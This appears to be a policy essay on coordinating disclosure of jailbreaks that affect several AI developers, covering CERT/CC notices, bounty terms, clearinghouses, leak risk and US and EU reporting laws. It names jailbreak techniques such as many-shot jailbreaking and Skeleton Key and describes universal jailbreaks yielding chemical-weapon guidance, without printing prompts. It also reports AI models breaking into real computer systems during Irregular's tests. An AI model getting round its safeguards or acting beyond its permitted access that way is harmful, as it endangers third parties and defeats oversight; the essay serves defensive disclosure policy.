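The companies did not all get the same warning:

| Company | Notified (2025) | Days before publication | Status for first jailbreak | Statement |
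|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 6 | 50 | Unknown | None |
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Not affected | March 27 |
| Google | March 6 | 50 | Unknown | None |
| Mistral AI | March 6 | 50 | Unknown | None |
| OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | Unknown | None |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | Unknown | None |
| X (for Grok) | April 8 | 17 | Unknown | None |

X had about a third as much time as most of the other companies. The notice gives no reason, though CERT/CC may have struggled to find the right contact or learned only later that Grok was vulnerable. The notice lists Microsoft's Copilot as an affected service but doesn't list Microsoft among the companies notified, so it's unclear whether anyone warned Microsoft.

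CERT/CC described DeepSeek's service as affected but recorded its status as "Not Affected". DeepSeek said that the model had made up some of the material in the report, not leaked it from internal information. It called the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. The company seems to have accepted that the jailbreak worked and disputed only whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, so the status is misleading on its own.

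The CERT Coordination Center wrote that various companies had provided statements and changed their services to block the jailbreaks. Only one statement is public, so the other companies may have replied privately. These measures may have been enough to protect users, but outsiders could not check which of the eight services had been fixed.

Even so, the notice made clear to any official who read it that the weakness was shared by several companies and was not one company's failure. Amazon's report on Fable 5 apparently did not make this clear. CERT/CC also considered the number of companies affected when it judged the danger, which Anthropic's draft severity scale does not do. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own but thought that their presence across so many systems made an attack more likely.

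Developers had already warned each other directly in 2024. That April, Anthropic published a technique called many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with invented examples of a model complying. Before publishing, it had shared the details confidentially with researchers at competing companies. In June, Microsoft announced a jailbreak called Skeleton Key that had worked on models from several developers, and said it had told those developers first. In both cases, a large AI company found the flaw and knew whom to contact at its rivals.

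Independent finders can also go through a bounty company. In February 2026, 0DIN (2026) listed a low-severity jailbreak that worked on eight models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and X. It published the entry three days after the disclosure, whereas CERT/CC gave most companies 50 days. Three days might be enough to block one known prompt, but it is very short for a fix that requires retraining a model.

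### The terms a finder faces

A researcher who wants to report directly to the developers has to deal with very different rules at each one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described them as follows in August 2026:

| Developer | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Bounty programme, by application | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
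| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Open to anyone, unpaid | Finder agrees the publication date with Anthropic |
| OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Bounty programme, by application | Confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | Disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI | A safety email address | Bounty programme excludes jailbreaks |
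| Meta | None given | Disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks |

The confidentiality terms cause the most trouble when a flaw affects several companies. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example joins A's bounty programme and submits her jailbreak. If A's terms resemble Anthropic's or OpenAI's, she may need A's permission to warn B, C and D. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position ambiguous, and an academic without a lawyer would probably read ambiguous terms as a prohibition. Companies most need to hear about the jailbreaks that work on every developer's models, but these programmes could restrict that information to the first company that receives it. Before submitting anything, a finder in this position should get written permission to notify the other companies.

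Developers have a good reason for some secrecy. A working prompt that gets a model to help with chemical weapons is dangerous to publish, and a bounty programme would be reckless if it let participants post their results the next day. That justifies restricting publication, but not stopping a finder from sending the prompt to another developer's safety team, which has just as much interest in keeping it private. It also doesn't justify a permanent ban on describing, even in general terms, a jailbreak that no longer works.

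People who find jailbreaks have few ways to report them to companies that exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback buttons and got no acknowledgement. The buttons let users object to a particular answer but not explain the method that produced it, which an engineer would need to know. SpaceXAI gives an address, and in October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

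The two authors suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of this silence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's own records of a risk could help a plaintiff prove negligence. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that such fear influenced any particular company. Staying silent would also be risky, since an unanswered email describing a chemical weapon might look worse in court than a prompt reply.

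When a developer does respond, it usually judges the severity itself, by criteria that the finder can't see. Even FAR.AI, which has good contacts at many developers, finds that they set their own timetables and don't guarantee to act. With a shared jailbreak, one company may treat the report as an emergency while another gives it low priority. An embargo then has to last as long as the slowest company takes, or end before that company is ready.

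Barton-Cooper and Gleave are not neutral, since both find jailbreaks as part of their work and would benefit from better terms. But the restrictive clauses they quote are the companies' own words, and their complaint about Google's approach is mainly about what the forms allow a user to say, which anyone can check.

### Anthropic's cyber programme

Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks avoids most of these problems. The company set it up for Fable 5 after the export controls in June. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The terms also explicitly allow finders to report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

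Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cybersecurity than about biology because of political pressure rather than a difference in risk. The shutdown did give the company a strong reason to show that it handles such reports well. But there is also a case for treating the two subjects differently, because defenders can patch a software flaw after an AI model reveals it, while nobody can immunize people against a new pathogen in a few weeks. That would justify stricter rules on publishing biological prompts and answers, but not restrictions on what a finder may tell OpenAI or Google.

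The programme doesn't pay, so a researcher with a valuable finding may prefer a bounty programme with worse terms. Anthropic permits researchers to warn its rivals, but they would have to find the right person at each company, show that the jailbreak works on that company's model and negotiate a common date themselves.

### Too many forms, or none at all

To examine how much work it takes to report a flaw to several developers, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Four belonged to developers, each of which accepted reports only about its own products. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. AI researchers who had found flaws affecting several developers had repeatedly asked Longpre's group where to send them, and the group often answered that they would have to fill in several different forms.

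The survey classed eight of the 12 systems as coordinating with other organisations in some way, but found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models could plausibly have the same flaw. Only CERT/CC and Google asked on their forms whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, which recipients badly need to know.

Given these obstacles, some finders publish their jailbreaks on social media, while others keep them private. In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, said that a new jailbreak worked on all models but did not release it. Withholding a prompt keeps it from attackers who can't find it themselves, but it also prevents outsiders from testing the claim. Developers can't fix the weakness either unless the finder shows them the prompt privately, and someone less careful may discover the same technique. A trusted coordinator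 could help by running the prompt on each model and confirming how far the claim is true, without publishing anything.

### How one testing failure became four announcements

Telling several companies at once doesn't ensure that the public gets an accurate picture. In May 2026, AI models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests set up by the firm Irregular. OpenAI said that a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test machines connected to the internet, while the models had been led to believe they were in a simulation. No jailbreak was involved, but one flaw had affected several developers, and Irregular told them about it in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

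Each company then made its own announcement. Anthropic published on July 30 and OpenAI on August 4, according to the timeline in *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (Effort, 2026), an article very hostile to Irregular. *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) covered Meta's case on August 6.

The next day, an Irregular spokesperson called the three cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but would not say whether other clients had been affected (Martin, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). At least one other client, Google, had been affected. In September it confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems. Google had known since the end of July but felt that the incidents did not require public disclosure (The Irish Times, *Google says its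 Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, 2026).

The order of the announcements changed what people thought had happened. On July 30, it would have looked like a problem at Anthropic. A week later, it might have looked like an alarming series of AI models escaping from different laboratories. Constantin points out that four companies losing control of their models would be evidence of what the models can do, while one badly configured test environment is better evidence of how the companies manage a supplier. Google stayed out of the story for seven weeks because it said nothing. Like the Fable 5 report, the early announcements drew attention to the companies whose involvement happened to be public.

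A coordinator could have asked all four companies to publish on the same day and listed any that refused. Irregular was poorly suited to this role because it had set up the faulty tests and the affected companies were its clients. But Anthropic published within days of Irregular's notice, and waiting for the slowest company would have delayed that disclosure. A short delay would not have produced a complete account either, since Anthropic raised its count from three incidents to four on September 9. Companies could instead publish early and say clearly that the same flaw may have affected others.

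### Leaks and early fixes

The most common objection to multi-party disclosure is that more recipients mean more leaks. If each one has a probability *q* of letting the secret out during the embargo, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients does so is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With a 1% risk for each recipient, the chance of a leak is about 4% with four recipients and 63% with 100.

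The PHP2Shell case of October 2026 shows how many parties a joint disclosure can involve. PHP2Shell was a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites, and one of them let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, dates the first advisory to August 27. Close to 100 vendors were preparing for a joint release on October 22. On October 20, screenshots of an exploit tool began to circulate, and the security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. The PHP team moved the release up a day, to October 21.

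The security company Chainguard published repaired versions more than six hours before the new release time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, who had signed the June letter in support of Anthropic, said that other vendors had confirmed attacks using the flaws. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, reports that Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation replied that people had only been probing and trying. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17, which fits both accounts because those attempts may or may not have succeeded.

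Barnes thinks Chainguard was wrong, because somebody is always probing and no embargo could last if probing alone were enough to end it. This seems right as a general rule, though it's less clear how much harm the six hours did, given what was already public. The dispute shows that participants should agree in advance on what evidence would end an embargo early and who decides.

The leak objection is weaker for jailbreaks because fewer companies need to be told. A cross-developer jailbreak concerns perhaps five or ten companies, rather than the 100 in the PHP embargo, because the developer of a hosted model can protect every user by changing its own servers. With PHP, hosting companies and distributors all had to prepare their own copies of the fix. But a leaked jailbreak may be easier to use than a PHP flaw, which takes some skill to exploit, because a good jailbreak prompt may work for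 anyone who can paste it into a chat window.

Secrecy may also protect less than it used to. Lorenc said that one of the original researchers told Chainguard on October 16 to expect something in PHP. That night, before it had the details, Chainguard found the same flaw using its own tools and a frontier AI model with only a basic prompt. If a competent team can rediscover a flaw overnight from a hint, a long embargo mostly keeps information from defenders. The same is probably true of many jailbreaks, since FAR.AI built hundreds of universal ones from techniques that were already largely public.

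### Flaws with no fix to wait for

An embargo makes less sense if no fix is coming. If Google is right that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix, any embargo will either end before a fix is ready or last indefinitely.

This objection sets too high a standard for a fix. Anthropic built a classifier against the Fable 5 technique in under three weeks, well within the 45 days CERT/CC usually allows before disclosure. Coordinators can base the length of the embargo on how long a developer needs for a measure like that, and leave the deeper problem of general robustness to research. They would still have to keep the full prompt private after the embargo ends.

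The objection is stronger when a rival's model gives an equivalent output without a jailbreak, because an embargo would then only delay publication. If Anthropic was right about the flaws in Amazon's test, the other developers would have needed to know about the finding but would not have needed to keep it secret while they worked on a patch.

### A form, a clearinghouse and an industry channel

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to reduce the paperwork, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Only six fields are compulsory. The finder can download the finished report or choose which developers, coordinators and incident databases FLARE-AI sends it to.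 By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy, so it is a less attractive target for thieves.

FLARE-AI would save the researcher in the earlier example a lot of time, but it can't make C answer her. It suggests recipients based on the models that the finder names as affected, so if Amazon's researchers had used it to report a jailbreak tested only on Anthropic's models, it would not have suggested sending the report to OpenAI or Google. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

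Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would do more than pass reports on. It would accept reports all year, grade them by one published standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would also help developers exchange data for training classifiers, pay finders from a fund to which the developers contribute, and publish figures on how long each company takes to fix its jailbreaks. (It would have a different job from Gold Eagle, the US government clearinghouse that reportedly deals with access to new models.)

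The published repair times might do the most good. CERT/CC's notice put "Unknown" beside six companies' names, and none of the six had added a public statement by the last revision four days later. A company can easily ignore one entry like that, but it would have more trouble explaining to customers a regular table showing that it takes three times as long as its rivals. The clearinghouse would also have weaknesses. Criminals and spies would want to steal its collection of working jailbreaks, and it would depend on funding from the companies it was grading.

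The Frontier Model Forum already provides a third channel, an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It is probably the quickest way for one large developer to warn another, and its small number of recipients limits leaks. But independent researchers can't use it, and it doesn't reach developers outside the Forum. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how much they use it, because outsiders currently can't tell whether they share jailbreaks every week or hardly ever.

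All three proposals depend on competitors cooperating. A company that tells its rivals about a jailbreak admits a weakness and saves them the work of finding it. It also benefits if they fix the flaw, because its own repair is less useful when attackers can switch to another vulnerable model. The events of 2024 suggest that developers will share a flaw when they found it themselves and can choose the timing. They have been less forthcoming when an outsider found it, which is when a neutral coordinator matters most.

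Anthropic and OpenAI could change the terms of their bounty programmes to let finders tell other affected developers in confidence, without asking first. This would need no new institution and hardly any cooperation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend such an exception, along with one for governments. Anthropic already allows finders to warn other vendors under its cyber programme, so it would only have to extend that permission to biology and chemistry.

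## When and what to tell governments

The finder of a jailbreak can tell officials after the developers have fixed it, on the same day as the developers, or before some of the developers know. If the flaw is serious and may affect several companies, the finder should usually send a short notice to a technical agency on the same day as the developers. Reporting is largely voluntary, because neither US nor EU law clearly requires anyone to report a jailbreak that has caused no harm.

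### Telling the government after the fix

The best-known example is Meltdown and Spectre, a set of processor flaws that let a malicious program read data belonging to other programs. Google's researchers reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017, and the companies planned to publish on January 9, 2018. Journalists worked out what was coming, so the companies published on January 3 instead. US authorities learned of the flaws when the public did. Intel later told Congress that it had not warned the authorities because it had no sign attackers were using the flaws. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some of its customers in advance, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba.

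The secrecy largely worked, since nobody has shown that attackers used the flaws during those seven months. But the late warning led CERT/CC, which had not been part of the embargo, to advise people at first to replace their processors. It then changed its advice to installing updates.

The best argument for waiting is that an agency can't leak, exploit or overreact to a flaw it doesn't know about, and the developer can have a repair to show officials when it tells them. This argument is stronger for hosted AI models than it was for processors, because only the developer can change a hosted model's safeguards. Government departments had to update their own computers against Meltdown, so an early warning would have given them more time to prepare. Officials who learn of a jailbreak early can do little except watch for the attacks it makes easier and warn the likely targets. That would be well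 worth doing for a jailbreak that helps people attack hospitals, but pointless for one that produces textbook examples.

The main risk of waiting for a fix before telling governments is that the warning comes too late or never comes. Somebody has to decide when a jailbreak counts as fixed, and the developer has an interest in applying a lenient standard. If several companies are affected, the warning has to wait for the slowest one. When CERT/CC last revised the public notice on the two jailbreaks of 2025, it still listed six companies' status as unknown, so a finder waiting for confirmation from all of them might never have told a government.

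### Telling the government first

Since September 2021, China has required by law that companies that make network products report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it, whether or not a fix exists.

Log4Shell tested the rule within three months. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found the flaw and reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, on November 24, 2021. This was normal coordinated disclosure. The ministry said it received a report on December 9, fifteen days later, when details were already spreading publicly. It then suspended Alibaba Cloud from its threat-sharing partnership for six months, according to Chinese press reports. It was debatable whether the 48-hour deadline applied to Alibaba, since the flaw was in somebody else's software, but the suspension still gave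 Chinese companies a strong reason to tell the state early.

The Chinese government can also use what it learns. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report, Cary and Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares vulnerability reports with other bodies, including some that work with China's intelligence service. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese state hackers' growing use of unknown flaws probably reflected the new rule. The increase suggests a link but doesn't prove one, because those hackers may have become better at finding flaws themselves.

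American agencies have also kept flaws for their own use. The National Security Agency (NSA) held EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers, for several years. It warned Microsoft only after learning that somebody might have stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals.

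A jailbreak is probably less tempting than EternalBlue to an agency in the developer's own country. EternalBlue gave the NSA access to other people's computers, while a jailbreak gives it answers from a model that it may be able to use legally with fewer safeguards. A foreign intelligence service without such access would gain more, so which government a finder tells matters as well as when. If the affected models come from companies in the United States, France and China, privately telling one of those governments gives it a temporary advantage over the other two.

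There are still good reasons to go to a government first. A developer might not answer, as happened when Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a chemical weapon and got an automated reply. If criminals are already using the jailbreak, the police and the likely victims need to know at once. A company that stands to lose money may also play down a flaw, and only a government can force it to act.

Amazon told Anthropic about the Fable 5 jailbreak first, but there is no public sign that it told any other developer before Andy Jassy spoke to officials. The export controls that followed about a day later show the danger of acting hastily, though the administration would say it acted quickly on purpose.

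However, a government can learn of a jailbreak early without acting hastily. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government, so whenever it finds a jailbreak, part of the state knows before the developer does. When it found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, it reported them to OpenAI and tested the next version of the safeguards. It is a research body and can't order a company to withdraw a product. Jassy, by contrast, took his warning to Scott Bessent, a cabinet member the president listens to. Whether early knowledge leads to hasty action therefore depends largely on which part of the government hears first and what it can do with the information.

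### Telling everyone on the same day

The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want would work this way. When developers share a flaw, same-day notice has a clear advantage over the other two practices. Officials see the list of affected companies in the first message, so they are less likely to mistake a common weakness for one company's failure. They can also question the developers while the evidence is fresh, and no company can delay the warning by being slow to fix its model.

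The main risk of telling governments is leaks, a concern that led to a dispute over the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. It requires a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reports go to a national incident response team and to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The requirement took effect on September 11, 2026.

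In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the text, about 50 security experts objected in an open letter. They warned that dozens of government agencies would have access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which attackers might steal and intelligence services might misuse. They also thought early reporting would discourage researchers from working with manufacturers. They asked the EU to drop the reporting duty or start the reporting deadline only once a fix was available, and to forbid agencies from using the reports for surveillance or attacks.

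The experts won some changes, but not to the 24-hour deadline, which they most wanted changed. The final act lets a national team withhold a report from its counterparts in other countries on security grounds in exceptional cases, and its preamble exempts flaws that researchers find in good-faith testing. The deadline therefore applies when an attacker is already using the flaw, which is when governments most need to know about it and secrecy protects the least. It is too early to say whether the reports will leak.

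The experts are concerned about the number of recipients because each one adds to the risk of a leak. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the flaw, telling five developers carries about a 5% chance of a leak. Adding three government agencies raises it to about 8%. Adding one agency in each of the EU's 27 member states instead would raise it to about 28%. Telling governments therefore adds little risk if the notice goes to a few bodies, but much more if they pass it on freely.

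A finder can reduce the damage from a leak by leaving out the prompt. Most officials need to know which models fail, how often and with what result, and only the staff who reproduce the jailbreak need the exact wording. Even a vague warning can help an attacker, since Chainguard found one of the PHP flaws after hearing only that something was coming. But an attacker who hears that "a jailbreak affects three companies" learns very little, because somebody can nearly always find one.

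For a minor jailbreak, a summary after the fix is enough. Too many reports about jailbreaks that produce publicly available information would make serious ones harder to notice. Telling the government first makes sense when people are in immediate danger or the developer won't respond. In other serious cases, it seems best to tell the government and the developer on the same day, provided the government report goes to people who can test the claim. In the United States the obvious choice is CAISI, although it is part of the department that imposed the controls on Anthropic.

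Some finders can't freely choose when to tell governments. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the confidentiality terms that can stop finders from warning other developers can also bar them from telling governments. Finders barred in this way can't tell governments even after the flaw is fixed, unless the developer agrees.

### What the US executive order set up

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for two things that a finder might mistake for a jailbreak reporting system. They are in different sections of the order.

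Section 2(d) directed the Treasury Secretary to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others. It is meant to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, check them and help distribute patches, and companies take part voluntarily. The section does not mention jailbreaks, and its wording is a much better fit for flaws that AI finds in ordinary software than for flaws in the AI's own safeguards.

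Section 3 of the order provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can show the government a model before release, and states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. Amazon's researchers reported their jailbreak after Fable 5 was released, so the order did not specify where they should send it.

The framework might contain more than the order requires. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the administration presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on August 4. But it was still secret in mid-October, and a finder can't follow reporting rules that only the largest developers have seen.

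The clearinghouse opened on July 14, twelve days after the order's deadline, under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities. The order gives it no role in deciding who can use new models, although press reports that month said it would do so.

At the start, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run daily operations, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). By September, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon were managing Gold Eagle together. The initiative supplements existing disclosure programmes and discloses flaws through VINCE, an online platform run by the same Carnegie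 Mellon institute as CERT/CC.

This connection might give people who find jailbreaks an indirect route to government. They could send a jailbreak that affects several developers to CERT/CC and let its staff decide whether to tell Gold Eagle or another agency. CERT/CC has already handled such jailbreaks, and its form accepts anonymous reports, according to Longpre and colleagues. But no public information shows that Gold Eagle would consider jailbreaks part of its remit.

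It may also be slow. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that CERT/CC lacks the analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for review. She thought a clearinghouse that checks reports, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected would be valuable. But she called a central store of unpatched flaws "a juicy target for adversaries", essentially the European experts' objection applied to Washington.

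Others doubted that the government should run such a system. Alex Stamos, who had organised the June letter supporting Anthropic, said that private companies were doing the job well and that Congress had assigned the government's part to CISA. Experts also criticised the choice of the Treasury to lead. Moussouris said that researchers have decades of trust in CERT/CC and working relationships with CISA, and that the Treasury has neither. Dan Lorenc doesn't expect anyone to report to Gold Eagle first, but he sees a use for it when a flaw needs national coordination, as a jailbreak that works on several developers' models might.

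An earlier CISA plan was closer to what jailbreak finders need. Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025) describes a playbook the agency published in January 2025 on how companies can report and share details of security threats to AI models, which was also voluntary. By August 2026 the agency had much less capacity to run such a system, since Cybersecurity Dive reports that the administration had cut it back and frozen many of its partnerships.

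Companies also worry about what happens to them after they report. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) relays a lawyer's warning that a bank reporting vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. A 2015 law protects companies from some liability when they share information about cyber threats, but Wiley's lawyers warned in early September that it would expire on September 30 unless Congress renewed it. They also advised companies to check whether it covered everything they did through Gold Eagle. A developer reporting a weakness in its own safeguards would have even more reason to check, because the law was not obviously written to cover jailbreaks.

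### Whether the law covers a harmless jailbreak

Europe, California and New York have reporting laws written for AI, but they mostly cover incidents. A jailbreak that a researcher finds and reports before anyone misuses it is usually not an incident under their definitions.

| Rule | Must someone report a harmless jailbreak? | Who has a duty to report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
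| US executive order, section 2(d) | No | Nobody | Gold Eagle, if a company chooses to report |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Not as an incident, but perhaps as a change in risk | Developers that signed its safety chapter | The AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | No | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
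| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Apparently not | Large developers of frontier models | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. The act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for AI systems in high-risk uses such as medical devices, based on the same definition. If a researcher gets a model to explain how to attack a power station and nobody acts on the answer, neither article requires a report.

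The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a detailed way to comply with Article 55. Its deadlines for a first report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines also apply to incidents, but the code separately requires developers to update the risk report they give the AI Office if they have reason to think, for example after a near miss, that their case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. A universal jailbreak could undermine a case that relied on strong safeguards, even if nobody had misused it, though a narrow one like Amazon's probably wouldn't. Because the code leaves this judgement largely to the developer, it is a weak way of making sure that officials hear about a flaw.

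OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the act but can choose another way to show that it does.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident the law lists require actual harm, such as injuries after somebody steals a model's weights or developers lose control of it. The other covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A jailbreak doesn't fit that description, because the user deceives the model. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, but the same definition applies,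 so someone who finds a jailbreak that has caused no harm has nothing to report under the law.

New York came closer to covering jailbreaks, but later amendments seem to have undone that. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, counted a "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" as an incident if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A serious jailbreak could have met that definition without hurting anyone. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, but its amended definition of an incident largely follows California's.

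There is a reasonable case for leaving harmless jailbreaks out of these laws. Timm and colleagues found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two products in a single study, and a state office that received a form for each would learn little. But a law could set its threshold by what a jailbreak gets a model to do, as the first version of the RAISE Act roughly did, and cover the few that matter. Under the current laws, a developer could know for months that one prompt gets its model to give serious help with cyberattacks and have no clear duty to tell an American government until somebody got hurt.

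None of these laws requires an outsider who finds a flaw to report it. Amazon's researchers were testing Anthropic's product, so neither Amazon nor a university in the same position would have had to tell anyone about the result.

### What Anthropic promised and what its rivals promised

Anthropic went further than the law requires when the export controls ended. On June 30 Anthropic promised that when it identifies "significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns", it will quickly investigate and notify the appropriate government counterparts. It will also share the safeguards it builds in response, so that the government can test them independently. The other commitments were to:

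- give officials early access to its most capable models and the safeguards around them;
- show them its threat intelligence reports before publication;
- take part in the clearinghouse;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic's promise about jailbreaks has no deadline and does not define "significant". Anthropic considers the jailbreak in Amazon's report minor, so by its own judgement it might not have had to tell the government about the finding that led to the promise. The company could use the severity scale it drafted in July to set a threshold, such as reporting everything rated medium or above within three days, but it has not publicly linked the scale to the promise. The promise also does not cover what Anthropic would do if a jailbreak worked on a rival's model.

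Its competitors' public commitments mostly don't cover telling governments about jailbreaks. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and others had submitted their latest models for government review by late June, while the White House was pressing Meta to sign up. These reviews let officials look for jailbreaks themselves, but they don't commit a company to pass on the ones it hears about later.

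On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a wider agreement at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the agreement's four points focus on internal controls and independent audits. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and to have a board-level committee review progress, but Duball's account includes no promise to report jailbreaks. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the administration announced no means of enforcement.

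Anthropic seems to be the only one of the six with a public promise to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks. The others may do so privately, and OpenAI works closely with government testers. But an unequal duty to report could mislead officials, as Amazon's report did, because if one company reports its jailbreaks and five don't, the company that reports will look the least safe.

### What a notice should contain

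An official who receives a report needs to know whether the flaw belongs to one company, and that takes surprisingly little text. Suppose a finder sends this notice about three invented companies:

> Between May 3 and May 5, I tested one model each from A, B and C through their public apps. I did not test D or E. When I sent the request directly, A and B each refused it 20 times out of 20, and C answered it 18 times out of 20. With the jailbreak, A answered 14 times out of 20 and B never did. I did not adapt the prompt for B. The answers would save a skilled attacker some time. A, B and C received this notice today. Nobody has confirmed a fix.

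The official can learn from it that A's safeguard failed and B's held against this prompt, although 20 failed attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%, and an adapted prompt might do better. C had no safeguard against the request, so if an order took only A's model off the market, attackers would move to C. Whether D and E are vulnerable is unknown, and somebody should test them before anyone calls the flaw specific to A.

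Some items in the following list come from existing proposals and practice, and the rest are a synthesis based on the dispute over Fable 5 and the research on transfer. No published source gives the whole list. The last column applies it to what is public about Amazon's report.

| Item | Where it comes from | What is public about Amazon's report |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested, with version and access channel | Longpre and colleagues, from interviews with developers | Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, but not the access channel |
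| Models not tested | Synthesis | No rival's model named, and no public statement about which ones the researchers left out |
| Attempts and successes for each model | Synthesis | No figures |
| Results without the jailbreak | Synthesis, adapted from the control tests by Timm and colleagues | Fable 5 refused the direct request; Anthropic later published results for other models |
| Severity, and who judged it | Anthropic's draft scale; Barton-Cooper and Gleave on published grading criteria | No score; Anthropic calls it minor and officials called it a national security threat |
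| Who else knows | Partly from CERT/CC's and Google's forms, which ask about publication; the rest is synthesis | Amazon, Anthropic, US officials and Moussouris, and perhaps others |
| State of the fix, with test results | CERT/CC's public notices; Anthropic's promise to share new safeguards | No announced fix on June 12; a classifier that blocked the technique over 99% of the time by June 30 |

The table shows what outsiders know, but Amazon may have told the government more. Its full report might include the number of attempts or a note about other companies' models. But Moussouris read the report and mentioned neither, and she had good reason to mention a comparison with rivals if it contained one.

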